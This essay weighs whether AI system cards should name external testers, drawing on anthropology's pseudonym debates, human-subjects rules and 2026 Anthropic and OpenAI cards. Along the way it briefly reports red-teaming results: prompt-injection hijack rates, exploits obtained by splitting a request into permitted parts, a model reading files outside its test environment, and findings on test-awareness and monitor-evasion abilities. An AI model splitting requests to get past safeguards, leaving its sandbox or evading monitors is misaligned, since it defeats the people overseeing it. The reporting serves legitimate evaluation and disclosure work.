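# Naming external red-teamers and evaluators in AI system cards: risk, truth, credit and consent

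## Pseudonyms in research and unnamed testers in system cards

In a system card, an AI developer describes a model, its tests and its safeguards at release. Outside experts, such as virologists, chemists, security researchers and specialist firms, run some of the tests. Developers often report an expert's judgment that a model is dangerous or harmless without naming the expert. Similarly, anthropologists often give invented names to the people they study. A few anthropologists have questioned this practice since at least the 1970s, and their arguments for and against it are relevant to whether system cards should name outside testers.

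Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports a test in which experts worked out catastrophic weapons scenarios with the model's help and scored that help from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 3 means guidance comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. Anthropic names none of the three and does not make clear whether they were its staff or outsiders. A reader weighing that 0 against the other two scores would want to know whether the third expert knew more than the others, knew less, or had picked a harder scenario.

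### System cards and the people who test for them

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from an AI safety centre in Norway, defines system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The centre compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent the documents were and how far an outsider could verify them, not the models themselves. Anthropic publishes a card with each model release and publishes risk reports covering all its models on a separate schedule. The September card runs to more than 200 pages, and most of the evaluations in it are Anthropic's own.

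An external red-teamer is a person outside the developer who tries to make a model fail or cause harm, to help the developer find its weaknesses. OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a campaign runs. The company chooses testers to suit the risks it wants to examine, decides which version of the model they will use, and gives them an interface and instructions. The testers write prompts and record the model's responses, usually with a category, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. OpenAI then turns some of the prompts into repeatable automated tests.

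Red-teamers have found problems that nobody had planned for. Those testing GPT-4o's speech feature caught the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice, and those testing DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit images. Ahmad and colleagues also favour using independent experts from outside the company because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, and so strengthen trust in the results. They suggest that developers might publish testers' "backgrounds and focus areas", but do not mention names.

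A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims about it. METR and Apollo Research, for example, each work with several developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides this work into three kinds. In the first, outside teams run evaluations with their own methods. In the second, they review the developer's methods, as they did when OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to estimate what a malicious user could get out of it, an experiment too expensive for most outsiders to repeat. In the third, subject experts probe the model directly and fill in structured surveys.

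Roughly, a red-teamer is a person looking for failures and an evaluator is an organisation checking a claim, but the categories overlap in practice. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, count academic groups and specialist firms among red-teamers. Developers also use the terms differently. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology experts to try out scenarios on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and to score how much it helped. OpenAI calls this expert probing and reserves "red teaming" for attacks on particular safeguards. Anthropic's chemists did something very similar, which Anthropic calls expert red teaming. Readers comparing the two companies' cards therefore have to look at what the testers did rather than what the work is called.

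OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one particular test and an assessment as the broader judgement that evaluations and other evidence support. It also lists what a standard for evaluation reports should require: the claim under test, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks on validity. The list does not include who did the testing. That may matter little for an automated benchmark, since the score should be about the same whoever runs it. It matters more for an expert's rating, which depends partly on the expert who gives it.

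### From a full name to no mention

The table lists seven ways a developer can name a tester or leave her unnamed, ordered roughly from most to least identifying. The tester, her employer and her finding are invented.

| Form | What readers get | The same tester in each form |
|---|---|---|
| Individual naming | The tester's own name | "Marta Quillhaven, a virologist at Calder Assessments, got no useful help from the model." |
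| Persistent handle | A pseudonym that its owner uses across many works, so that it gathers a reputation | "The red-teamer known as capsid_crow got no useful help from the model." |
| Organisational attribution | The name of the testing organisation, without the people who did the work | "Calder Assessments got no useful help from the model." |
| Pseudonym | An invented name that stands for one person in one text | "Dr Reed (not her real name) got no useful help from the model." |
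| Role description | Only a position or an expertise | "A virologist got no useful help from the model." |
| Aggregate number | A count or statistic with the tester somewhere inside it | "Eleven of twelve outside experts got no useful help from the model." |
| Omission | Nothing about who tested | "The model gave no useful help in testing." |

Developers can combine these forms, for instance by naming an organisation and describing its staff's expertise. OpenAI used the aggregate form in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme under which AI developers report on their practices. It wrote that more than 100 external red-teamers, representing 45 languages and 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o before launch. These figures describe the group without giving information about any individual member.

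The order is only rough because how much a phrase reveals depends on how many people it fits. The anonymity set is everyone who matches what a text reveals about an unnamed person, and the smaller it is, the weaker the anonymity. "A virologist" fits thousands of people, but "a virologist at Calder Assessments" might fit two, in which case organisational attribution plus a job title comes close to a name. With a persistent handle, readers may know a great deal about the owner's past work and still not know her name.

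Anonymity also differs from confidentiality. A person is anonymous when readers cannot tell who she is. Confidentiality is a promise by those who know who she is, or what she said, not to pass it on. A developer that recruits and pays a virologist knows her name, so she can be anonymous only to everybody else. If the developer calls her only "a virologist" in print and a colleague recognises her from the way she framed the test, she has lost her anonymity even though the developer kept its promise. Conversely, some developers thank a tester by name at the back of a card but keep confidential which findings were hers.

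In AI testing, testers often owe confidentiality to the developer, whereas an anthropologist promises it to the people she studies. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require testers to hold the company's information in strict confidence, including the terms of the agreement itself, and to submit publications to the company for review and approval. The excerpts do not address whether OpenAI will publish or withhold a tester's name. An unnamed expert in a system card may therefore have a strict duty of secrecy without having been promised confidentiality in return.

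### How pseudonyms became the norm in anthropology

Anthropologists used pseudonyms long before university ethics boards asked for them. Sjaak van der Geest's *Anthropology Anonymous?* (2021) describes a tradition of disguising participants and fieldwork sites to protect people's identities. Early anthropologists also hoped for universal knowledge, which was probably another reason to leave out names, since a general account of kinship has little need to name the man who explained it.

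The ethical argument took hold after the Second World War, when revelations of wartime atrocities, some committed in the name of medical experimentation, led many disciplines to base their ethics on protecting human subjects. The American Anthropological Association's *Past AAA Statements on Ethics* shows this change in one profession. A 1948 resolution dealt mainly with scholars' freedom to publish without interference from their sponsors, but made that freedom conditional on protecting the interests of the people and communities studied. A 1967 statement added a responsibility for their personal privacy.

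The American Anthropological Association's council adopted the Principles of Professional Responsibility in May 1971. The text as amended through 1986 states that "Informants have a right to remain anonymous." This right applies when a researcher has promised anonymity, and also when the two sides have reached no clear understanding to the contrary. The association told its members to warn informants that anonymity might fail by accident, despite every effort to protect it. It also asked other professionals to respect a colleague's pseudonyms and not reveal the people behind them.

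The 1971 wording treats anonymity as a right, so people can waive it and be named. Practice was stricter. In two hypothetical cases in a 1987 handbook on anthropological ethics, a community asks an anthropologist to print real names, and the anthropologist uses pseudonyms anyway. Review boards reinforced the habit, because applicants knew the boards expected pseudonyms and so promised to use them.

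The association's later codes give participants more say. The American Anthropological Association's *AAA Ethics Code 2009* required researchers to find out in advance whether people wanted anonymity or recognition, and to make every effort to comply. The American Anthropological Association (2012) then required informed consent to cover, at a minimum, expectations about anonymity and credit. The 2012 code forbids falsifying evidence but permits a pseudonym as a minimal change to protect the source. *Beyond Pseudonyms* (2024) grants that a pseudonym can offer some confidentiality, but objects that researchers often treat changing a name as though it settled their ethical obligations.

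### McGranahan's two reasons

The anthropologist Carole McGranahan, who works with Tibetan exiles, argued in 2021 that pseudonyms are about truth as well as risk. She drew much of her material from her book *Arrested Histories* (2010), on the citizens' army that fought China's People's Liberation Army in defence of Tibet and the Dalai Lama. The book refers to people by their real names, by pseudonyms, or by what she calls a subject position, a role description such as "a veteran" or "an official". She used real names for historical material, as historians do, and pseudonyms or subject positions for ethnographic information and political opinions. Where the two overlapped, she decided based on the political context. She discussed these options with the people concerned, some of whom appear in all three forms.

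Under the risk rationale, writers should withhold names to protect people from harm. The army's story is controversial among Tibetan exiles, and people told McGranahan things in private that they would not have said in public. One young woman in Delhi complained that schools do not teach the history of the resistance, because the people who control the present also control the past. McGranahan calls her "a young Khampa woman", meaning a woman from the region of Kham. Leaving out her name gave her privacy and made it easier for her to deny that the words were hers. Sometimes the speaker judged the danger, and sometimes McGranahan did. She describes judging future risk as nearly impossible, and she tended to err on the side of caution.

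The truth rationale is that withholding names suits claims meant to hold for a group rather than one speaker. "This is the first time I've told my story" appears in the book as the words of "a veteran", and several other men had told McGranahan the same thing. The label lets the sentence describe something many veterans shared, where a name would make it read as a fact about one man. For McGranahan, an ethnographic truth begins in one person's experience and could hold for anyone in the group. She sees something similar in survey percentages, which make people anonymous through scale and which some readers trust more because they are impersonal. But she does not think the rationale makes pseudonyms necessary. Scholars can make broad claims while using real names, and readers outside the discipline may take an invented name as a reason to doubt the research.

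A friend of one exile family looked through McGranahan's book, found the mother under a pseudonym, and concluded that McGranahan did not know her name. Another acquaintance, Ngawang, had urged McGranahan to print the veterans' names so that people would know who they were and what they did. McGranahan compromised by thanking everyone by name in the acknowledgements and disguising most of them in the text. Ngawang's husband, Tachen, a veteran who was proud of his service, appears in her earlier work under another name or as "a Khampa veteran". Since his death, McGranahan has wished she had always called him Tachen.

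McGranahan argues for "the thoughtful, rather than default use of pseudonyms", and says outright that these stories are not a case for abolishing them. Sometimes a claim or the people themselves require names, and sometimes there are good reasons to leave names out. She wants researchers to make that choice together with the communities they work with, and to explain it to readers.

McGranahan writes about ethnography and does not discuss AI, but some of her reasoning applies easily to system cards. A tester, like a veteran, can face consequences for what appears under her name, and a developer, like an ethnographer, decides how to present people whose knowledge it relies on. The truth rationale is harder to apply. McGranahan could credit a sentence to "a veteran" because other veterans had told her the same thing, whereas the chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 disagreed with both of the other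 chemists whose scores Anthropic describes.

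## Who is named in system cards, and who is not

OpenAI used to thank individual testers by name. Its 2023 system card for GPT-4 listed outside experts who had tested the model before release, with a notice that taking part was not an endorsement. Its cards for GPT-4V, GPT-4o and o1 had similar lists.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, has no such list and does not name any individual tester. OpenAI has since revised the card several times and added appendices on three more products, but has not added a list. The card's bibliography does name the researchers behind GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system.

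Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which it thanks "all of our external testers" and says the relevant sections describe their contributions. Those sections mostly credit organisations. The table compares the two cards.

| | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements | General thanks, without names | None |
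| Testing organisations named | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan, Frontier Design Group | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular |
| Organisations left unnamed | The platforms that supply crowd workers | Four private red-teaming organisations |
| People identified only by expertise or number | The experts who rated weapons scenarios; the biologists and graders in a planning exercise | 14 experts surveyed about danger thresholds; 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders at a workshop |

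### What readers learn from an organisation's name

Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs tested whether Fable 5.1's safeguards would stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing and sent more than 6,500 requests, each trying to reproduce an attack on a publicly documented software flaw. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks, meaning cases where it might have got past the safeguards.

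Anthropic then read the transcripts and played down all 11. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each permitted. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Anthropic may be right, but this is the developer's interpretation of an outsider's findings. The testing firm is named, so readers who doubt that interpretation know whom to ask.

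An organisation's name also lets readers follow its work from one developer to another. Gray Swan, which builds automated red-teaming tools, appears in both cards, so readers can see that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same supplier. For Anthropic, it ran an automated attacker that drew useful information from Fable 5.1 on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. For OpenAI, it measured how often instructions hidden in outside content could hijack the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests for the two companies were different, so their results can't be used to rank one company's models against the other's.

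The organisations that OpenAI names can also state the limits of their work. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and found little deception or sabotage. It warned that this result was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, partly because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but said it had not directly tested whether the model succeeds in doing so.

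SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra on evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. Astra gave the first response SecureBio had seen to earn full credit on both criteria. SecureBio's expert reviewers then raised concerns about the plan's efficiency and reliability, which left it unclear whether it would work in practice. Readers know that the reviewers work for SecureBio, but not who they are or how many of them looked at the response.

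OpenAI gives much less detail about the four private organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra, or get past its safeguards. It describes them as experienced and says it has worked with them for a long time. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI asked them to submit their attacks so that it could reproduce them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

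A failure to find something is stronger evidence when the search was thorough. OpenAI gives no names, hours or number of attempts for these four organisations, so readers cannot judge how skilled the teams were or how long they searched. Anthropic's account of Trajectory Labs shows that a developer can publish such details about similar work. Anthropic is also inconsistent, as its summary credits one incident, in which the model read files outside its test environment, only to "a partner".

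### The people behind the findings

Even when a developer names an organisation, the people who made the judgments usually stay anonymous. Anthropic worked with Frontier Design Group on an exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. Independent experts scored the plans from the plant pathologists' teams slightly higher overall, but could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan.

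Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists with a strong model can largely make up for their lack of specialist knowledge. That conclusion depends on the graders' expertise, since less expert graders might also have failed to tell the plans apart. Anthropic calls the graders "independent domain experts" and does not name them. A fuller role description, such as "plant pathologists with ten years' experience", would help readers more here than an unfamiliar name.

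Anthropic describes the panel that rated weapons scenarios, including the chemist who scored the model at 0, as experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. Some of the biologists had also tested the earlier Mythos 5, and they rated the new model as equal or worse. This comparison is useful because the same people judged both models, but Anthropic does not say how many there were. If it gave each expert a fixed code, readers could follow one person's scores across system cards without learning that person's name.

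Some outsiders influence a card's conclusions without testing the model. OpenAI introduced three biology tests to help decide whether Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its safety framework. It based the thresholds for all three partly on a survey of 14 external experts. In one test, models predict how well coronaviruses enter cells. Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, so a much lower threshold would have changed the result.

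OpenAI admits that setting these thresholds is difficult and calls them preliminary. It does not say what fields the 14 experts work in, how they answered or how much they disagreed. It says more about the 25 people at a two-day workshop on future biological threats, who included virologists, synthetic biologists and researchers working on AI in biology.

Among its data suppliers, OpenAI names the company Velocity Bio, which provided unpublished measurements of a human protein, but attributes the coronavirus data to "an academic collaborator". The data cover three previously uncharacterised bat coronaviruses, so the collaborator may have wanted to avoid attention, or may not have published yet.

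Crowd workers get the least individual recognition. Anthropic hires them through data-work platforms to compare the model's answers, evaluate its safety and carry out adversarial testing, so some of them do a form of red-teaming. It describes its standards for their pay and wellbeing without naming the workers or the platforms. Testers can be just as anonymous in promotional material. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that "testers" found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones, but it doesn't identify the testers.

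### What evaluators publish themselves

A named evaluator can publish its own account of how its findings got into a card. Anthropic's September card quotes METR at length on whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, and introduces the passage as findings that METR shared. On its website, METR (2026) explains that it did the work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Readers need those facts to judge how independent the passage is. An anonymous panel member could not publish a similar note without revealing that she had been on the panel.

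METR followed the same procedure for the next card, in November. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and again disclosed that Anthropic could edit the summary.

METR also lists itself, rather than individual staff, as the only author in the suggested citation for each summary. For the 5.1 evaluation, it interviewed someone at Anthropic, whom it describes only as a member of the company's "AI R&D Intel team". METR, like developers, therefore prefers organisations and roles to names, and a rule requiring developers to name individual evaluators would also change how METR presents its own work.

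Evaluators gained more access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports, so it has less control over them than it had over the summaries in its system cards. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

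These arrangements make the evaluators more independent, but they don't necessarily make individuals more visible. In its summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, METR directs readers to its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which draws on much more internal information. Readers can use such reports to judge METR's record as an organisation, but they cannot tell from the name "METR" alone which staff made a particular judgment.

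### What the law requires, and the reasons developers give

Some outside testing now helps developers meet legal obligations. Anthropic engages external evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, which it can do without naming anyone. The EU code calls for signatories to include any available reports from external evaluators in the model report they send to the EU's AI Office. The regulator therefore gets more information than the public, and the code does not require companies to name testers in a system card.

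Developers are therefore largely free to choose whom to name, and they say little about how they choose. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it withholds its detailed biological threat scenarios because they could help an attacker, and the names of the software in which Astra found new flaws because the flaws may still be unpatched. It gives no reason for not naming the four red-teaming organisations or the 14 experts. Anthropic gives no reason for not naming its expert panel, either beside the panel's results or where it thanks its testers. Readers cannot tell whether a biosecurity expert on that panel asked to stay anonymous or whether Anthropic never asked if she wanted to be named.

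## Is a red-teamer a research participant or a contributor?

Whether Anthropic should have asked that expert about her name depends partly on her role on the panel. Researchers usually keep the people they study anonymous and credit the people who help with the study. McGranahan was studying the Tibetan veterans she wrote about. A developer that publishes a system card is studying a model, and if its testers are helping with that study, an anthropologist's reasons for using pseudonyms may not apply to them.

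The Common Rule, the US regulations on research with human participants, defines a human subject in *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), 2020). The term means "a living individual about whom an investigator" does one of two things in the course of research. The first is to obtain information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then use, study or analyse them. The second is to obtain, use, study, analyse or generate private information that can identify the person.

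A tester's status depends mostly on the word "about", because most outside testing would meet the other conditions. "Interaction" includes ordinary communication, and "research" means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

Suppose a red-teamer persuades a model to explain how to get round DNA screening. The developer learns a fact about the model from her prompts, and would have learned the same fact if a colleague had typed them. The developer also holds facts about her, such as her bank details, but it doesn't analyse those to learn anything general, so on this reading she is not a human subject.

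The Common Rule binds only institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, as Kaushik, Lipton and London explain in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022). A developer testing its own model will often fall outside it, so the definition is useful here as a guide rather than as law. HHS does not count biography, journalism or oral history as research when the work focuses directly on specific individuals, so the person a biography describes is not a human subject. The protections are for people whose details serve as data for a general claim.

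### The argument over crowd workers

Machine-learning researchers have struggled with the word "about" because they rely on crowd workers, who label, rate or write text for small payments through online platforms. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) searched 6,776 papers from three leading language-processing conferences and found 703 that used crowd workers. Only 14 of those mentioned review or exemption by an ethics board.

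Shmueli and colleagues argue that a task can reveal more about the worker than researchers intend. Marking the nouns in a sentence reveals little, but deciding whether a post is hate speech may reveal the worker's politics, and writing a story may reveal much more. They rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for factual labelling, medium for evaluation and high for writing. By that ranking, a red-teamer who composes her own attacks reveals more about herself than an expert who scores a plan.

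They conclude that the status of crowd workers can be a "gray area", and they warn that counting all of them as human subjects could put university researchers at a disadvantage to industry. Later writers have made this position sound firmer than it is. Kaushik and colleagues cite the paper as suggesting that all crowd work in machine learning is human-subjects research, and *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) summarizes it similarly.

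Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information about a worker from information that only comes from her. In two of their examples, workers attack a model, much as red-teamers do. In one study, some workers wrote questions for 15 cents each, while others earned a further 15 cents for every question that fooled a model. The researchers compared the two groups to learn how each arrangement affected the workers' behaviour, so the workers were human subjects. In another study, workers chatted with a bot and tried to provoke unsafe replies. The researchers used these replies to train safer models, rather than to learn about the workers, so the workers may not have been human subjects.

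For workers of the second kind, Kaushik and colleagues argue that how we classify a task should depend on the task and not on who performs it. Researchers often label their own data, so if a crowd worker does the same labelling, either both are human subjects or neither is. They think neither is, because a researcher labelling data is making materials for the study, and her labels are not evidence about her. If supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, since colleagues constantly supply each other with information. Crowd workers who do such tasks are therefore best seen as extra members of the team.

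This fits much of red-teaming. Anthropic had its own STEM Fellows red-team Mythos 5.1 with instructions similar to those it gave its experts. If the fellows were helping Anthropic study the model, the experts were too.

A tester's status can change later, though. Kaushik and colleagues describe researchers who trained models to predict which crowd worker had written a given text, using datasets that others had collected and released with anonymised worker identifiers. The collection and the analysis may not have needed ethics review separately, but a single study doing both would have. Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole and propose extending the Common Rule to researchers who release such data as well as those who analyse it. A developer could similarly keep its red-teamers' transcripts and later study which testers find the most failures. A tester's consent to be named beside a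 jailbreak she found does not cover being named in a ranking of red-teamers.

### People whose performance is the result

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not significant.

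Hong and colleagues wanted to learn about models, but their evidence was about the volunteers, such as whether each could keep a cell culture alive. The volunteers were therefore human subjects, and the researchers treated them as such. An ethics board approved the trial, and every volunteer gave written consent. Each had a secret code for submitting samples and a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use in the study. The codes also helped to prevent the people assessing the samples from knowing who had used a model.

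These volunteers should be anonymous by default. Readers need to know how many people failed, but naming the students who failed would only embarrass them. The paper does name its 12 authors, who designed the trial, ran it or analysed the results.

The same person can be a participant in one study and a contributor to another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices knew little biology, but some were expert red-teamers by profession. These red-teamers were human subjects in the study, because the researchers scored their answers and catalogued 28 kinds of behaviour, including deference to the model.

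Human baselines raise the same issue less visibly. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a task in which the model studies a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics has given the task to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic calls a model's ability notable if its average score beats the 75th percentile of those people, and a second, higher threshold is the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design.

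These 57 people provided the scores that the model is measured against and did not test it themselves. The information is therefore about them, and they should be anonymous by default, even though they are highly skilled. Anthropic says they came from "the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market", and in one place calls them "candidates". That word suggests a hiring exercise, although Anthropic does not say it was one. If it was, someone who applied in 2019 could hardly have expected her answers to become a standard for language models. Under the Common Rule, information counts as private if a person gives it for a specific purpose and reasonably expects it to stay unpublished. Dyno's records could then contain identifiable private information even if Anthropic's charts do not.

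A better description of the group would help readers more than its members' names. Anthropic reports how many people took the RNA task and how long they were told to spend on it, but not how Dyno recruited them or whether they agreed to this use of their scores. Such gaps are common. Wei, Paskov and colleagues, in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers had built them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, ask developers to describe who formed a human baseline and how they were recruited. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposed format, includes an item on ethics oversight for human subjects.

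### People and organisations that judge the model

An organisation that writes its own findings is the easiest case. METR, for example, drafted the passage about its work in Anthropic's September card, and it can't be a human subject because it is not a "living individual". Readers need to know whose argument they are reading, as they do with a journal article, so cards should attribute such passages by default, at least to the organisation.

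The paid specialist who rates a model's plans is harder to classify. Her rating is meant to be information about the model, and she reaches it using trained judgement, as an author or a peer reviewer does. That is a reason to credit her by name. But the rating also contains information about her.

On Anthropic's rubric, a 2 for uplift means that the model "saves expert meaningful time" and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. How much time it saves depends on what the expert already knows, so her score partly measures her own knowledge. The experts also guided the model in producing the scenarios, and then rated how feasible those scenarios were. A low feasibility score might reflect badly on the model, the expert's guidance, or both.

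University ethics boards would probably disagree about whether a red-teamer is a research participant. According to University of Washington guidance quoted by Shmueli and colleagues, asking people what they think about something usually produces information about them. Whittier College's board, quoted by Kaushik and colleagues, holds that questions about products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not make someone a human subject. Under Loyola University's broader guidance, collecting data through interviews or surveys and publishing it is enough. Boards also differ over routine crowd work. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board confirmed that building language datasets, including experiments on how to collect the data, was exempt from its oversight.

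McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial answer in their rules for human graders. A report must give graders' qualifications and any institutional affiliation, and for full credit it must also say how many there were and how they were recruited. It may leave out details likely to identify an individual, although on a small panel the required details could identify someone anyway. The standard covers benchmarks, not red-teaming, but a grader's work is close to a specialist red-teamer's.

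On balance, the developer should credit the specialist by name by default, because it is relying on her judgement and not measuring her ability. It should ask whether she wants to be listed as a panel member and, separately, whether she wants her name linked to her score. Even a list that doesn't link names to scores gives her limited privacy. If it named three chemists, any reader would have a one-in-three chance of guessing who gave the 0, and a colleague who knew their views might do better. Hers is the hardest of the four cases because the judgement she deserves credit for is also what she may want to keep private.

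### Weiss on "anti-citation"

In 2021 the anthropologist Erica Weiss questioned the line between contributor and participant in her own discipline. She pointed out that anthropologists cite other scholars for their ideas but hide the names of the people they study, even when those people have ideas too. She calls hiding the names "anti-citation" and argues that it implies that what a participant says represents her group and could have come from any other member, while a scholar's analysis belongs to the scholar. She compares this to the distinction between unskilled labour, which employers treat as interchangeable, and skilled labour.

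Weiss's best example is Tsipy Levy, an ultra-Orthodox social worker in Israel who also teaches at university level and publishes academic work. Levy belonged to a group of Jewish and Muslim social workers concerned about a form of domestic abuse in religious life that the authorities did not recognise. In an article about the group, Weiss gave Levy an invented first name when quoting her remarks at its meetings, and described her religion, gender and job. But when she quoted Levy's publications, she cited her by surname, like any other scholar, and left those details out.

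Readers of the article met an ultra-Orthodox woman expressing frustration and, elsewhere, a scholar calmly analysing the same problem, with no way of knowing that they were the same person. Because her spoken remarks appeared as evidence and her written ones as part of the discussion, they seemed to come from two different kinds of people. Weiss thinks pseudonyms misrepresent participants in general, not just academics, and hopes they will become the exception. This goes further than McGranahan, who asks that they be used thoughtfully.

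Something similar happens in system cards. In its account of the crop-disease exercise, Anthropic credits Frontier Design Group with the main interpretation and says it agrees, as one scholar might cite another. It also reports that the "specialists" noticed a trade-off between resistance genes acting on connected pathways, which the model had failed to flag. Noticing this took expertise, but Anthropic identifies the people who did so only by their category. OpenAI's Astra card likewise cites the researchers who automated red-teaming but names nobody who did it by hand.

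The parallel has limits. Weiss's activists wanted publicity, and some hoped to show her work to donors, whereas a chemical weapons expert may prefer to stay anonymous. The plant pathologists were also partly research subjects, since the graders scored their teams' plans and the best generalist team beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure. Naming them would credit their insight, but it would also let readers narrow the losing specialists down to one of two teams. On the other hand, Levy had publications in her own name, while a tester whose contract requires the developer's approval to publish may have no public record of her work other than a credit in the system card.

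### Is a paid tester just an employee?

A developer might reply that red-teaming is an ordinary job. The developer pays a contractor to test a product and publishes the results under its own name, as companies do with most of their employees' work. Nobody expects a car manufacturer to name the people who ran its crash tests. Kaushik and colleagues give this view some support by arguing that employment and workplace law should protect workers who are not human subjects.

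But payment is a poor guide to who should be named. The volunteers in the virus trial earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus, but they were still human subjects with good reason to be anonymous. METR did its work on Mythos 5.1 without pay, and Anthropic named it. Shmueli and colleagues similarly argue that paying crowd workers does not remove a researcher's ethical duties towards them.

Readers do expect to see employees' names on some documents. Staff of Scale AI and SecureBio, for example, appear as authors on Zhang and colleagues' study of the same risks that system cards cover. This expectation seems to depend more on the type of document than on the terms of employment. System cards fall somewhere between a research paper and a product manual, so the convention for them is not yet settled.

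The comparison with an employee also leaves out the independence that outside experts are supposed to bring. If the developer keeps them as anonymous as its own staff, readers have to trust the company's choice of experts.

The objection is stronger for routine work. If hundreds of crowd workers compare pairs of answers, listing them would tell readers almost nothing about the result, and their platform identifiers can expose them. An Amazon Mechanical Turk worker's identifier has also served as her account name elsewhere on Amazon, so a web search could lead to her product reviews. Pay and conditions matter more for these workers than a byline, but employment law may not be enough to protect either. *Ethics Whitepaper* reports that crowd workers often earn very little, have no guarantee of payment and have nowhere to complain.

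A specialist is in a better position to bargain, so she can reasonably agree to work without credit. Kaushik and colleagues accept that prior agreements may affect what people are entitled to, although such agreements do not change what kind of activity the work is. A contract signed before she starts could therefore settle whether the developer will name her.

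## The risk rationale: who could be harmed by being named

A specialist who can bargain over whether a developer names her still has to work out whether her name in print would do her harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said that they leave experts unnamed to protect them, but it is the most obvious reason they could give, and it is the first of McGranahan's two reasons for pseudonyms. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

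1. Being named in a system card exposes a tester to harm.
2. Withholding her name prevents that harm.
3. The harm outweighs what she and the readers lose when her name is missing.
4. The developer is the right party to decide.

A developer can justify leaving names out by default only if all four claims are true. If only the last is false, many testers should still go unnamed, but they should make that choice themselves.

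### Harms a name could bring

The experts on Anthropic's weapons panel mostly used a version of the model without its usual refusals. If a system card named a chemist on the panel, a would-be attacker would learn that she knows the subject and that she has seen what the model wrote about it. He might try to bribe, trick or threaten her, or break into her accounts to look for transcripts.

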